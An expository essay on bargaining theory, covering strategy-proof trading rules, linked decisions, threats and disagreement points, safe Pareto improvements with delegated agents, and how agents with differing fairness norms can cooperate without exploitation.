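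Fixed offers are especially useful when we know something about what the parties want. A buyer and a seller never have the same favourite outcome, because the buyer wants to pay less and the seller wants to receive more. Requiring a rule to choose a shared favourite therefore excludes no rules, and random dictatorship would let one trader take the other's money. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that posting a price in advance is essentially the only way to give both traders a best policy that does not depend on what the other does. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana (2021), in *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices*, extended this to several goods, for rules that use no lottery, never leave a trader worse off, and give the seller exactly what the buyer pays.

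The baker and the cook could fix an exchange rate in the same way. They might agree to trade flour for rice at one for one. Each would say how many sacks they want to exchange, and they would trade the smaller number. Neither can gain by lying, because whoever names the smaller number already gets exactly what they want, and the other cannot force them to trade more. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson proved in 1995 that, for two people, trading at rates fixed in advance is the only kind of rule that is both strategy-proof and voluntary. Here both want to exchange two sacks, so they reach the market allocation. If the cook wanted to exchange only one, they would trade only one, even though a different rate might have allowed a trade better for both.

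A badly chosen price can waste most of the gain. With a fixed price of p, both traders accept with probability p(1 − p). When they do, their values differ by 1/2 on average, whatever the price, so the expected gain is p(1 − p)/2. At a price of 0.9, this is 27 percent of the full gain. Whoever sets the price doesn't need to know the traders' actual values, but does need a fair idea of their likely range.

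### Hidden values and many partners

Even if no acceptable rule makes honesty the best policy, it may be possible to reduce the gains from lying. Armstrong suggests hiding one's own utility function and dealing with many partners, in addition to finding out what the other party really wants, for instance by inspecting its code or history.

The double auction shows how much hiding one's value can help. Suppose the seller honestly asks for what the object is worth to her, and the buyer's value is 0.6. If he knows her value, he can offer exactly that and take the whole gain. If he knows only that her value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, his best offer is 0.4. Compared with honestly offering 0.6, this gets him a lower price from sellers who ask for less than 0.4 but loses the deal with those who ask for between 0.4 and 0.6.

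| What the buyer does | His expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Offers his true value, 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lies without knowing her value | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Lies knowing her value | 0.18 | 0 |

Lying doubles the gain of a buyer who knows the seller's value, but adds only a third for one who doesn't. The seller also does better when her value is hidden, though she still loses more than half of what she would have got from an honest buyer. Hiding values therefore reduces the harm from lying but does not make honesty the best policy. When both sides hide their values, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some deals that would benefit both will fail.

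Having many partners has a stronger effect. Armstrong argues that a lie designed to exploit one partner may not work on another. In a market, a lie also has less influence on the price. Ausubel and colleagues report a 1994 result by Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams about markets with m buyers and m sellers, in which a single price balances the declared supply and demand. As m grows, the misstatement in each trader's declared value shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, and the loss of efficiency shrinks at least as fast as 1/m². With ten times as many traders, the lies should be about a tenth as large and the loss about a hundredth as large.

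In a large market, a trader has little to gain by exaggerating. Their offer changes the price only if it is one of the offers next to the point where supply meets demand, which is unlikely, and exaggerating still risks missing a good trade. But the other potential partners have to be real alternatives. Ada can't protect herself by bringing in more ship enthusiasts unless they also have sites that are good for growing gardens.

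### Paying for honesty

An outside sponsor can make honesty the best policy by giving each trader the whole gain from the trade. If the buyer declares at least as high a value as the seller, they trade, with the buyer paying the seller's declared value and the seller receiving the buyer's. The sponsor pays the difference. A trader's own declaration affects whether they trade but not the price they get, so neither can gain by lying. With values uniform between 0 and 1, this costs the sponsor an average of 1/6 per meeting. The extra trades add only 5/192 to the double auction's average gain of 9/64, so the subsidy is more than six times the improvement, although the traders receive the money.

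The sponsor can reduce the cost by introducing a margin k. The buyer pays s + k, the seller receives b − k, and they trade if b exceeds s by at least k. Each trader still does best by being honest, whatever the other does.

| Margin | Expected gain from trade | Sponsor's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | Loses 1/6 |
| 1/4 | 9/64 | Breaks even |
| 1/2 | 1/12 | Earns 1/24 |

A sponsor who breaks even on average can therefore achieve the same 84 percent as the double auction, without the traders having to guess each other's strategies. A fixed price does worse because the money has to balance in every trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that a broker who controls access to the market profits most from a margin of 1/2. This margin halves the gain from trade, and the broker keeps half of what is left.

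The traders can cheat the sponsor by working together. If the buyer always declares the highest possible value and the seller always declares zero, the buyer gets the object for nothing and the sponsor pays the seller the highest possible price.

People may also fail to notice that honesty is in their interest. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) reports an experiment with a full subsidy, in which forty students acted as buyers or sellers for fifty rounds, with a random partner in each. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, the subsidy had led to more deals but many fewer than the theory predicted, possibly because the instructions were confusing. This time the instructions stated that a buyer would earn his value minus the seller's offer, making it clear that his own offer does not affect the price he pays. Participants still shaded their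 offers. There were only two sessions, but together with the earlier experiment they suggest that a strategy-proof rule does not guarantee honest behaviour, at least among people who are used to haggling.

### Linking many decisions

When the same parties face many similar decisions, they can do without a sponsor. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives the example of two people who vote on whether to do a or b, each of whom cares either a little or a lot. If they disagree, it would be best to follow the one who cares more, but both would always claim to care a lot. If they have two such decisions to make, a rule can let each of them claim this only once. Each then has to say which decision they care about more, and has a reason to say so truthfully.

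The general method gives each party a budget of declarations. For K similar decisions between two parties, it works as follows:

1. Choose a target rule that would be efficient for each decision if everyone were honest.
2. Work out how often each party is expected to have each possible utility function. If the chance of a particular one is 1/5 and there are 500 decisions, the party should have it about 100 times.
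3. Ask each party to declare a utility function for every decision, using each possible function exactly the expected number of times.
4. Apply the target rule to each decision as if the declarations were true.
5. Let each party look at the full set of results and withdraw if it would be better off with no deal on any of the decisions.

In Jackson and Sonnenschein's bargaining example, the seller's value for each object is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the buyer's is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Under the target rule, they trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, at a price equal to the average of the two values. If they trade only one object and the buyer is honest, a seller whose value is 0.1 expects to gain 0.25 by being honest and 0.32 by declaring 0.3.

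If they trade many objects, she can't declare 0.3 for an extra object without giving up that declaration on another. Suppose she declares 0.3 for an object worth 0.1 to her, and 0.1 for an object worth 0.3. Her expected gain from the first object rises by 0.07. But she now sells the second too cheaply, sometimes for less than it is worth to her, and her expected gain from it falls from 0.16 to 0.05. The swap therefore lowers her total expected gain by 0.04.

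This is true in general because the target rule is efficient. If one party rearranges its declarations among the decisions, the other party still faces each declaration equally often and is no worse off on average. If the rearrangement made the first party better off, the target rule could have been improved for one party without making the other worse off, so it would not have been efficient.

The parties still have to lie sometimes. A seller who values 103 of the 500 objects at 0.9 must declare something else for at least three of them. Jackson and Sonnenschein estimate that the share of forced lies falls in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions would reduce it to about a tenth. *A note on linked bargaining*, by Zachary Cohn, gives a refined method for buyers and sellers in which the losses shrink exponentially as the number of decisions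 grows.

A budget that forces someone to lie once can lead him to lie more than once. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022), which corrects the original proof, gives the example of someone who faces three decisions and must declare A, B and C once each. His true types are A, A and B. He could lie only once by declaring A, C and B. But if being treated as a C when he is an A would be terrible for him, he will prefer to declare A, B and C, which takes two lies. With n possible types, he may lie up to n − 1 times as often as the budget forces him to, though the share of lies still falls towards zero as decisions are added.

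Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, calculated a limit on errors for a realistic number of decisions. Suppose a doctor chooses among three medications for each of 200 patients, and a regulator limits how often the doctor can prescribe each one. If the limits match the true frequencies in the population, at most 10 percent of patients are expected to get the wrong medication. They also proved that no other method without payments can improve on the general guarantee behind this figure.

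### What the budget must assume

Whoever sets the budget needs to know the frequencies, but not what a party wants in any particular case or what the parties believe about each other. The frequencies must come from a source other than the parties' declarations. If one year's declarations determine the next year's budget, a party can profit by exaggerating in the first year.

Small errors in the frequencies do limited damage. Ball and Kattwinkel found that if the limits underestimate the need for one of the three medications by one percentage point, fewer than 2 percent of patients get the wrong one when there are many patients. A larger error could be serious for a party whose needs are unusual. If the seller happens to value all 500 objects at 0.7 or more, she has to declare low values for many of them to stay within the budget, and she sells those at a loss. The parties therefore need the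 option to withdraw, but only from all the deals at once, because someone who could reject individual deals would risk less by lying.

The method also assumes that a party's values are independent across decisions and of the other party's values, and that each party cares only about the total. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a simpler problem, in which a principal lets a better-informed agent make several decisions. Linking the decisions brings no benefit if the principal wants the best worst-case guarantee and knows nothing about how likely different circumstances are, either within each decision or across them.

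When the decisions arise one after another, the parties must also care enough about the later ones. An impatient seller would exaggerate the value of the first objects, even though she would then have to declare low values for too many of the later ones. Linking is also impossible if there is only one decision, as when Paul considers giving up meat in return for Victoria's donation.

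## Can a party gain by changing what happens if talks fail?

Even if Ada and Ben know each other's utility functions and report their own honestly, one of them may be able to gain by changing the disagreement point. Every rule described so far, except the plain sum, measures gains from that point, so moving it usually changes the deal.

Suppose Ada can commit to spending half of her site's effort on wrecking Ben's ship if they reach no deal. Without a deal, she would have half a garden and he would have nothing, so the disagreement point moves from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0). Their preferences and the deals they could make stay the same.

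| Rule | No threat | Ada threatens sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | (2.25, 2.25) | (2.375, 1.875) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (2.11, 2.67) | (2.17, 2.50) |
| Nash | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

Ada pays nothing for this if the talks succeed, because she never carries out the sabotage. Under equal gains, her utility from a deal between the swap and all gardens is

(9 + dA − dB)/4,

so a threat helps her whenever it would cost Ben more than it would cost her. The sabotage would cost him 1 and her 0.5, which raises her utility by an eighth of a garden.

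The Nash solution stays at the swap because the frontier has a corner there. Beyond the corner, Ben loses three ships for each extra garden Ada gets, so the product of gains rises only if Ben's gain from the swap is more than three times Ada's. The threat changes Ben's gain from 2 to 3 and Ada's from 1 to 1.5, so the ratio is still two to one.

But some threats can still move the Nash solution. If Ada could wreck Ben's ship without losing anything herself, and also sink a ship he already owned, the disagreement point would be (1, −1). Ben would then gain four times as much as Ada from the swap, and the Nash solution would move to about (2.17, 2.5).

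### Nash's model of threats

In Nash's 1953 model, both parties can make threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe it as a game in two stages:

1. Each party independently chooses a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no deal. The two threats together determine the disagreement point.
2. The parties get the Nash solution for that disagreement point.

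Each party chooses the threat that gets it the best final deal, given the other's threat. Because the deal is always on the Pareto frontier, any change that helps one party hurts the other. Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same payoffs. His theory can therefore predict a division even when the disagreement point isn't specified in advance.

We can use the same two stages with the equal gains rule. Suppose that Ben can also commit to sabotage, spending half his effort on wrecking Ada's garden, and that they end up with nothing if both carry out their threats. The table shows the resulting deals.

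| | Ben makes no threat | Ben threatens sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Ada makes no threat | (2.25, 2.25) | (2.125, 2.625) |
| Ada threatens sabotage | (2.375, 1.875) | (2.25, 2.25) |

Each party does better by making the threat, whatever the other does. If both make it, they reach the same deal as if neither had, but if talks fail, they now get (0, 0) instead of (1, 1).

If the parties can also pay each other, and utility is measured in money, the Nash solution splits the gain equally. A party's payoff is then half the largest possible total, plus half the amount by which its disagreement payoff exceeds the other's. All that matters about a threat is its effect on this difference. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give an example that looks symmetric at first:

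| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses top | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| Row player chooses bottom | (−2, −1) | (1, 2) |

The largest total is 3, and the Nash solution with threats gives 2 to the row player and 1 to the column player, even though one might expect 1.5 each because either player acting alone can guarantee an average of 0. The row player gets more because choosing the top row puts them exactly 1 ahead whatever the column player does. The column player can threaten to choose right, which would leave both with a loss, but the row player would still be 1 ahead.

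When only two parties bargain, neither gains from a threat that would hurt both equally. Kohlberg and Neyman show that such threats can bring gains in larger groups. They extend Nash's solution by averaging how well each possible coalition could threaten everyone else. If a regulator can block the work of a large number of people, the regulator's position is worth about a quarter of their total output, even though the regulator produces none of it. Two regulators' positions are together worth 42 percent of the output if the work needs approval from both, but only 8.5 percent if approval from either is enough.

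They also calculate that if a regulator who blocks the work without a good reason faces an expected punishment equal to a fraction c of the lost output, the position's value is multiplied by (1 − c)². An expected punishment of half the lost output reduces it from 25 percent to about 6 percent. These figures measure the temptation to demand bribes, which real regulators may resist.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

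Once the talks have failed, Ada would lose half a garden by carrying out her threat of sabotage, and she would gain nothing. If Ben expects her to change her mind, the threat will not affect him. Nash's two-stage game avoids this problem by treating threats as commitments. That is reasonable if Ada has signed a contract or set up a machine that will act without her, but not if she has only announced the threat.

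Abreu and Pearce found that a reputation for stubbornness can take the place of a commitment. In their model, two equally patient parties negotiate over many rounds, and what each does in the meantime affects the other, as when two countries negotiate a pollution treaty while both continue to pollute. The parties can sign a binding contract at any time. Each party has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy, and a rational party can pretend to be one.

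If there were no chance of meeting a stubborn type, almost any efficient division could be an equilibrium. With even a very small chance, each party can get nearly the payoff Nash's model predicts by always asking for that payoff, refusing anything less, and carrying out Nash's recommended threat while waiting. The other party can't be sure the stubbornness is pretended, and loses more the longer he holds out. Abreu and Pearce argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games of this kind than in Nash's original game.

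This makes Nash's model more plausible for long disputes, such as strikes and trade wars, where each side can inflict some damage every day. It gives less support for applying the model to a single large threat like Ada's, which she can carry out only after the negotiation ends.

### Preparing threats uses up resources

The threats discussed so far require no resources unless someone carries them out, but a country has to pay to build an army before it can threaten to use it. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, studied how the choice of bargaining solution affects how much countries spend on arms.

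In one model, two identical countries dispute a resource, such as land or oil. Each first turns part of its own holdings into weapons. They can then either fight over everything that is left or divide it peacefully and trade. If they fight, each country's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons. War prevents trade, so there is always a peaceful deal that both prefer. But weapons improve a country's prospects in a war, and therefore its disagreement point.

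If trade raises the countries' output by about 41 percent and each country starts with 100 units of the resource, the model gives the following results.

| How they settle the dispute | Units each spends on arms | What each can finally consume |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 50 |
| Equal gains | 41 | 83 |
| Nash | 37 | 90 |
| Equal sacrifice | 31 | 97 |
| Peace without arms | 0 | 141 |

The two countries build equally large armies, so neither gets a larger share than if they had built none. They arm most under equal gains, because changes in the disagreement point affect the split most under this rule. They affect the Nash solution less, because it also depends on how steeply one country's payoff falls as the other's rises. Under equal sacrifice, both countries fall equally far short of the best payoff they could hope for, so the disagreement point affects the split only by changing that best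 payoff.

The ranking can change when trade is very valuable. If trade at least doubles output, each country would rather have half the resource and a trading partner than own the whole resource. Its best possible outcome then doesn't depend on who would win a war, and under equal sacrifice neither country arms. Equal gains can also lead to peace without arms if trade multiplies output by between two and four, though for most of that range there is another equilibrium in which both countries arm. Under the Nash solution, both countries always arm to some extent.

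These results cover a single dispute between equals. Garfinkel and Syropoulos caution that if disputes recur, a country might choose war to eliminate its rival and save on arms later. Still, the model shows a cost of equal gains that the earlier comparison of rules left out. Someone choosing a rule for Ada and Ben might like equal gains because no new option can harm either of them, but it also gives them the strongest reason to prepare for sabotage.

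### A gift that Alice refuses

Parties can also waste opportunities by trying to keep their disagreement point favourable. A commenter on *Gains from trade* found an example of this under Armstrong's mutual worth rule, which scales each party's utility by what control over the other's choices would be worth.

Suppose Alice has 10 units of a resource, Carol has 9, and each wants as much as possible. The rule divides each party's gain by what she would gain from controlling the other, which is 9 units for Alice and 10 for Carol. A unit therefore counts for slightly more if Alice has it, so she gets all 19.

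Before they negotiate, someone offers a gift that would make both of them richer, giving Alice 5 more units and Carol 7 more. Only Alice can accept or refuse it. If she accepts, she will have 15 units and Carol 16, and the rule will give all 31 units to Carol, so Alice refuses.

The commenter suggested setting the disagreement point before Alice receives the offer. It would then stay at (10, 9), the rule would give her all 31 units, and she would accept. This works only if the parties agree on when the negotiation began. For example, if Carol had received a gift the day before, she would want it to count.

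The problem is extreme under the mutual worth rule, where a tiny advantage decides who gets everything, but it also arises under less extreme rules. Suppose a neighbour promises to help Ada and Ben if their talks fail, which would raise the disagreement point from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.9). Under equal gains, the deal would move from (2.25, 2.25) to (2.05, 2.85). Ada would therefore ask the neighbour not to promise this help, even though it would make her better off if she and Ben made no deal.

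### Telling threats from offers

A rule could avoid some of these problems by ignoring threats while still rewarding offers, but it needs a way to tell them apart. Armstrong's test is whether the other party would want you to be able to make the proposal. Ben is glad that Ada can offer to build ships, because the offer improves on what he would otherwise get, but he would rather she could not threaten to wreck his ship, because the threat leaves him worse off.

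The test depends on what "otherwise" means. If the status quo is one garden and one ship, Ada's sabotage is clearly a threat. But if she has been wrecking Ben's ships for years, he may welcome her proposal to stop. Her proposal would then count as an offer under Armstrong's definition, unless we take the status quo from before the sabotage began.

We could instead ask what a party would do if the other couldn't respond. Rebecca's proposal to Christopher then counts as an offer only if she would have given to the gun rights charity anyway. This test doesn't depend on history, but it requires knowing what she would have done in a situation that didn't occur. It also rewards people for becoming the kind of person who would do harm anyway. If Ada came to enjoy wrecking ships, she would wreck them whether or not Ben could pay her to stop, so her demand for payment would count as an offer.

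Armstrong also considered doing without the status quo, or disagreement point, as a party's zero. He suggested setting the zero at what would happen if an "anti-agent", who wanted the exact opposite of what that party wants, controlled the other party's choices. He acknowledged the drawback, potential threats, in the title of his follow-up, *Mutual Worth without default point (but with potential threats)*.

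For Ada and Ben, the drawback appears as soon as Ada can do damage. Without sabotage, the worst an anti-agent could do to Ben with Ada's site is build a garden, which leaves him with the one ship he can build himself. His zero is therefore 1, and the rule still selects the swap. Now suppose it is possible for Ada to wreck that ship and three others he already owns, without losing anything herself. Ben's zero falls to −3, while his best outcome is still 4. The rule now divides his gain by 7 instead of 3, so his preferences count for less than half as much as before. It selects all gardens and leaves Ben with no new ships, even though Ada has not threatened anyone.

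The pseudonymous writer Diffractor has tried to make bargaining solutions less sensitive to threats, starting from the formula above for two parties who can pay each other. Kohlberg and Neyman credit the formula to Lloyd Shapley, and Adam and Ehud Kalai discovered it independently and named it the coco value. As Diffractor describes it in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, each party names a fallback strategy, and the result of playing the two strategies against each other is the disagreement point. Under the coco value, each party chooses its fallback to come out as far ahead of the other as possible, even if both lose. Diffractor proposes "kinder fallback points" as a possible way forward on an open question. Diffractor's ROSE value is also meant to divide the gains without rewarding threats.

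A simple rule in this spirit sets the disagreement point by assuming that each party does whatever is best for itself if there is no deal. Sabotage would leave Ada with half a garden less, so she would not do it, and the disagreement point stays at (1, 1). But self-interest does not always single out one outcome. In Kohlberg and Neyman's example, the row player does best with top if she expects the column player to choose left, and with bottom if she expects right. The column player's best choice likewise depends on what the row player is expected to do. Two outcomes, worth (2, 1) and (1, 2), are therefore consistent with self-interest, and the players disagree about which one to choose. The rule also gives no protection against harm that benefits the party who causes it. If Ada could use the timber from Ben's ship to build a slightly better garden, wrecking the ship would be in her interest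 and would count as a legitimate fallback.

### Making failed talks less harmful

Another approach is to accept that threats may succeed and try to reduce the damage if talks fail. Suppose Ada and Ben send agents to negotiate for them under equal gains, and Ada's agent threatens sabotage. The agents usually agree on (2.375, 1.875), but one time in ten the talks break down and Ada's agent carries out the threat.

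Before the talks, Ada and Ben could also instruct their agents to bargain exactly as if the sabotage were real, but to build one garden and one ship as usual if the talks fail.

| | If the talks succeed | If they fail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sabotage | (2.375, 1.875) | (0.5, 0) | (2.19, 1.69) |
| Pretend sabotage | (2.375, 1.875) | (1, 1) | (2.24, 1.79) |

Ada and Ben both do better on average. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. "Safe" means that each principal does at least as well as before, whatever the agents would have done. Ada and Ben don't need to know how often the talks will fail or which deal their agents will reach, and they don't need to agree on what would be fair.

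The guarantee assumes that the agents bargain in the same way after receiving the instruction. Oesterheld and Conitzer justify this by assuming that agents treat two games with the same structure alike, even if the outcomes have different labels. But an agent who knows that a breakdown would now do less harm may hold out for more. If Ben expects Ada's agent to do this, he may prefer to keep the real sabotage, because the risk of losing half a garden makes her agent more careful. Ada could promise that her agent won't demand more than it would have otherwise, but to check this, Ben would need to know what her agent would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place.

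A surrogate goal is a version that one party can adopt alone. Ben could give his agent a new goal of protecting a worthless model ship, and make it care as much about losing the model as about losing his real ship. Ada can then threaten the model instead of the real one. If the talks fail and she smashes the model, Ben still has his ship.

This works only if Ada believes that the agent really cares about the model. She would find that hard to believe of a person, but perhaps easier to believe of a software agent whose code she could inspect. The agent must also care about the model only when someone threatens it, because otherwise it might give up real ships to buy the model a stronger display case.

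Ada must also have a reason to threaten the model instead of the ship, so she should lose slightly less by smashing the model than the half garden she would lose by sabotaging the ship. If she loses much less, Ben gets a worse deal when the talks succeed. For example, if she loses nothing by smashing the model, his agent will bargain as if the disagreement point were (1, 0), and equal gains will give (2.5, 1.5) instead of (2.375, 1.875). Ben's ship is safer, but he loses three-eighths of a ship whenever the talks succeed. Even if he sets Ada's loss correctly, he has to give her as much to protect the model as he would have given her to protect the ship.

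## What if the parties disagree about which division is fair?

Suppose Ada and Ben know each other's true utilities, make no threats, and agree on what happens without a deal. They can still fail to reach a deal because they sincerely disagree about what is fair. Ada thinks both should gain equally, which means (2.25, 2.25). Ben thinks the Nash solution is fair, which means the swap at (2, 3).

Both divisions are much better than acting alone. But if each party refuses anything less than what it considers fair, they get (1, 1). Ada then gives up a whole garden to avoid losing a quarter of one.

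Always giving in isn't safe either. If Ada accepts any deal that beats acting alone, a partner who knows this has a reason to adopt a theory of fairness that gives her only 1.01 gardens. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, illustrates this with two agents playing four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. If they always cooperate, each gets 12 points, and if they never do, each gets 8. One agent offers to cooperate in three rounds if the other cooperates in all four, which would give it 14 points and the other 9. The other agent would do better by accepting than if neither cooperated, but if it accepts, everyone who can predict its behaviour will make it the same offer.

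### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky's principle is to accept a deal you think is unfair only if the other side also gets less than you think it deserves. An agent that considers (12, 12) fair should turn down (11, 13) but can accept (10, 11), because the other side then loses by holding out for its own idea of fairness. In the 2013 version, each agent lists offers that get worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and the two work down their lists until they meet.

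In a later version for take-it-or-leave-it offers, *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) suggests refusing unfair offers at random, just often enough that the other side expects to gain less from them than from a fair offer. If you think the other side should gain g, and its offer would give it a larger gain G, you accept with probability just under g/G.

Ada thinks Ben should gain 1.25. The swap would give him 2, so she accepts it with a probability just under 1.25/2 = 0.625.

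| Ben's offer | Chance that Ada accepts | Ada expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.25, 2.25) | 100% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| (2, 3) | Just under 62.5% | 1.63 | Just under 2.25 |
| (1.5, 3.25) | Just under 55.6% | 1.28 | Just under 2.25 |

Ben can't profit by offering Ada less than equal gains. But if he proposes the swap because he sincerely thinks it is fair, they act alone about three times in eight. Under her policy, Ada loses an average of 0.375 of a garden and Ben loses an average of 0.75 of a ship, compared with what they would get if she accepted the swap. She accepts this loss to influence what Ben and her later partners will propose. A passage by Yudkowsky in *Probabilistic Negotiation* advises against refusing more often than this, because the unfair offer could be an honest mistake.

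The refusal also has to be final. If Ben could propose the swap again after being turned down, his chance of getting it would rise to about 86 percent and his expected gain to 1.72. Yudkowsky similarly warns that selling someone fewer paperclips at an unfairly low price does not deter them if they can get the same offer from another seller.

People already refuse unfair offers in experiments where one person proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Yudkowsky reports that people accepted $5 in 96 percent of cases, $4 in 79 percent, $3 in 45 percent and $1 in 20 percent. A proposer would therefore get $4.80 on average by offering $5, but only $1.80 by offering $1. People refused these unfair offers more often than his formula requires.

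It can make sense to reject unfair offers more often if other people are more lenient. Suppose most people accept $3 out of $10 in 70 percent of cases, so a proposer who offers them $3 expects to make $4.90. If more than one person in 14 accepts it in 90 percent of cases, and the proposer can't tell who they are, offering everyone $3 pays better than an even split that everyone accepts. Ada may have to refuse more than 37.5 percent of the time if Ben might mistake her for someone more compliant.

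### Armstrong's alternative and the charge of blackmail

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful scheme. Each party names the outcome it considers fair, then receives what it would get under the other's outcome. Ben's rule gives Ada 2 and Ada's rule gives Ben 2.25, so the result is (2, 2.25). They could achieve this by swapping sites and leaving one ship unbuilt three times out of four. Armstrong argued that this is the best they can do if each refuses to let the other have more than it considers fair.

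A party neither gains nor loses by changing its idea of fairness, because this affects only what the other party gets. One commenter objected that an agent with nothing at stake might treat the other side as badly as possible, and called such agents "pirates". Under Yudkowsky's scheme, by contrast, a pirate also hurts itself.

*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) states the idea formally. Each party has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. They choose an outcome that is in both sets, such that no other outcome in both sets is better for both parties. In one example, each party limits the other's utility and lowers that limit by a tenth of a unit for every unit its own utility falls below its fair share. The table applies the same penalty to Ada and Ben, and Ada always considers equal gains fair.

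| What Ben says is fair | Armstrong's scheme | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (2, 2.25) | (1.92, 2.22) |
| (1.5, 3.25) | (1.5, 2.25) | (1.39, 2.16) |

Without the penalty, Ada loses half a garden when Ben makes a more extreme claim, and Ben loses nothing. With the penalty, Ben also loses a little. But the penalty also leaves both of them slightly worse off when their disagreement is honest.

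The same commenter who worried about pirates admitted that the penalty looks like blackmail, since it destroys value to put pressure on Ben. He thought it was acceptable because Ben loses nothing by complying, and he expected the penalty to shrink towards zero among intelligent agents who could inspect each other's decision procedures. Another commenter argued that agents known to resist blackmail would do best with no penalty. Armstrong's own scheme is open to a similar objection, because Ada can threaten to lower Ben's share without losing anything herself. Someone replied that every system has this weakness, even random dictatorship, where a party can promise to be a kinder dictator if the other promises the same.

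Ada's refusal differs from sabotage because it never leaves Ben worse off than he would be acting alone. Yudkowsky's best argument for the penalty concerns a population in which a few agents give in to unfair demands. If demanding too much carries no penalty when the other side stands firm, even one agent who gives in makes it worthwhile to demand too much from everyone. When two agents who have learned this meet, they can lose all the gains from trade. For example, if Ada called (8/3, 1) fair and Ben called (1, 3.5) fair, Armstrong's scheme would give them (1, 1).

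### Abadarian trades

*Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022) recommends committing in advance to your own idea of fairness and being less likely to accept an offer the less fair it is by that standard.

If both parties do this, it matters who makes the offer. When Ben proposes the swap, they expect (1.63, 2.25). When Ada proposes equal gains, which would give her 1.25 where Ben thinks 1 is fair, he accepts with a probability just under 0.8, and they expect (2, 2). They can do better by agreeing on a single lottery over both proposals and no deal:

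- a 25 percent chance of Ben's proposal, the swap
- a 60 percent chance of Ada's proposal, equal gains
- a 15 percent chance of acting alone

This is worth (2, 2.25), the same as Armstrong's scheme. In practice, the parties would adjust the odds slightly so that each gets a little less than the other thinks fair and neither has a reason to exaggerate.

Ada and Ben waste less when their ideas of fairness are closer. If Ben favoured the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which is closer to equal gains, the chance of acting alone would fall to about 8 percent. A shared rule would still be better, but they can get most of the benefit without agreeing on what is fair.

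### Learning agents with different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when nobody plans for such a disagreement. In one of their games, two agents repeatedly choose between two options. Their payoffs are (4, 1) if both choose the first option and (2, 2) if both choose the second. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Maximising the total payoff selects the first option, an egalitarian rule selects the second, and the Nash solution is a coin toss between them, with expected payoffs of (3, 1.5).

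The researchers trained agents separately, as two companies might, and then paired them. In games with only one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with partners trained separately on the same welfare rule, and much worse with partners trained on a different one. In a game about collecting coins, some agents mistook their partner's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

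The agents did better when they could switch rules. Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable rules and let it pick again at random when its partner seemed to be following a different one. In the simple two-option game, coordination then failed only if the two sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepts either the plain sum or an egalitarian rule will end up following the egalitarian rule if its partner accepts nothing else, which gives the partner a reason to be inflexible.

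The agents in these experiments were small, had simple policies and knew each other's rewards. The experiments show that training an agent to cooperate doesn't ensure it will cooperate with someone else's agent, but we can't infer from them how often today's language models would fail in this way. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to discuss which principles to use. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) takes up a similar idea with language models. It gives them conflicting ethical frameworks drawn from philosophical texts and asks them to allocate resources in a task where no allocation satisfies every framework.

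Agents also have to deal with people's norms. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people trading chips tended to offer one chip for each chip they asked for, even though they had no reputation to protect. Bayesian software agents had many of their offers rejected but still earned the most. Frequent rejections are therefore not enough to deter a negotiator whose accepted offers are sufficiently profitable.

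### Commitments that clash

A commenter on Udell's post objected that committing to your own idea of fairness is an attempt to win the race to commit first, not a way to prevent it. If the other side has already committed to a different split, your commitment blocks a deal that would have benefited both sides.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows that the parties can fail to reach a deal even if each can read the other's code. In one example, two people, A and B, each send a program to arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the programs don't agree on a slot, both people get nothing. Suppose each person expects the other's program to demand its sender's favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists.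 Given that belief, each does best by sending a program that always insists on their own favourite, so neither program gives way and the two don't meet.

The problem is that both sides chose their demands before knowing what the other would do. Waiting would not necessarily help, because a party that adapts to the other's demand can no longer influence that demand. Ada's policy deters Ben only if he adjusts his offer to it. If he has already committed to the swap because he expected her to give in, her refusals leave both of them worse off without changing his offer.

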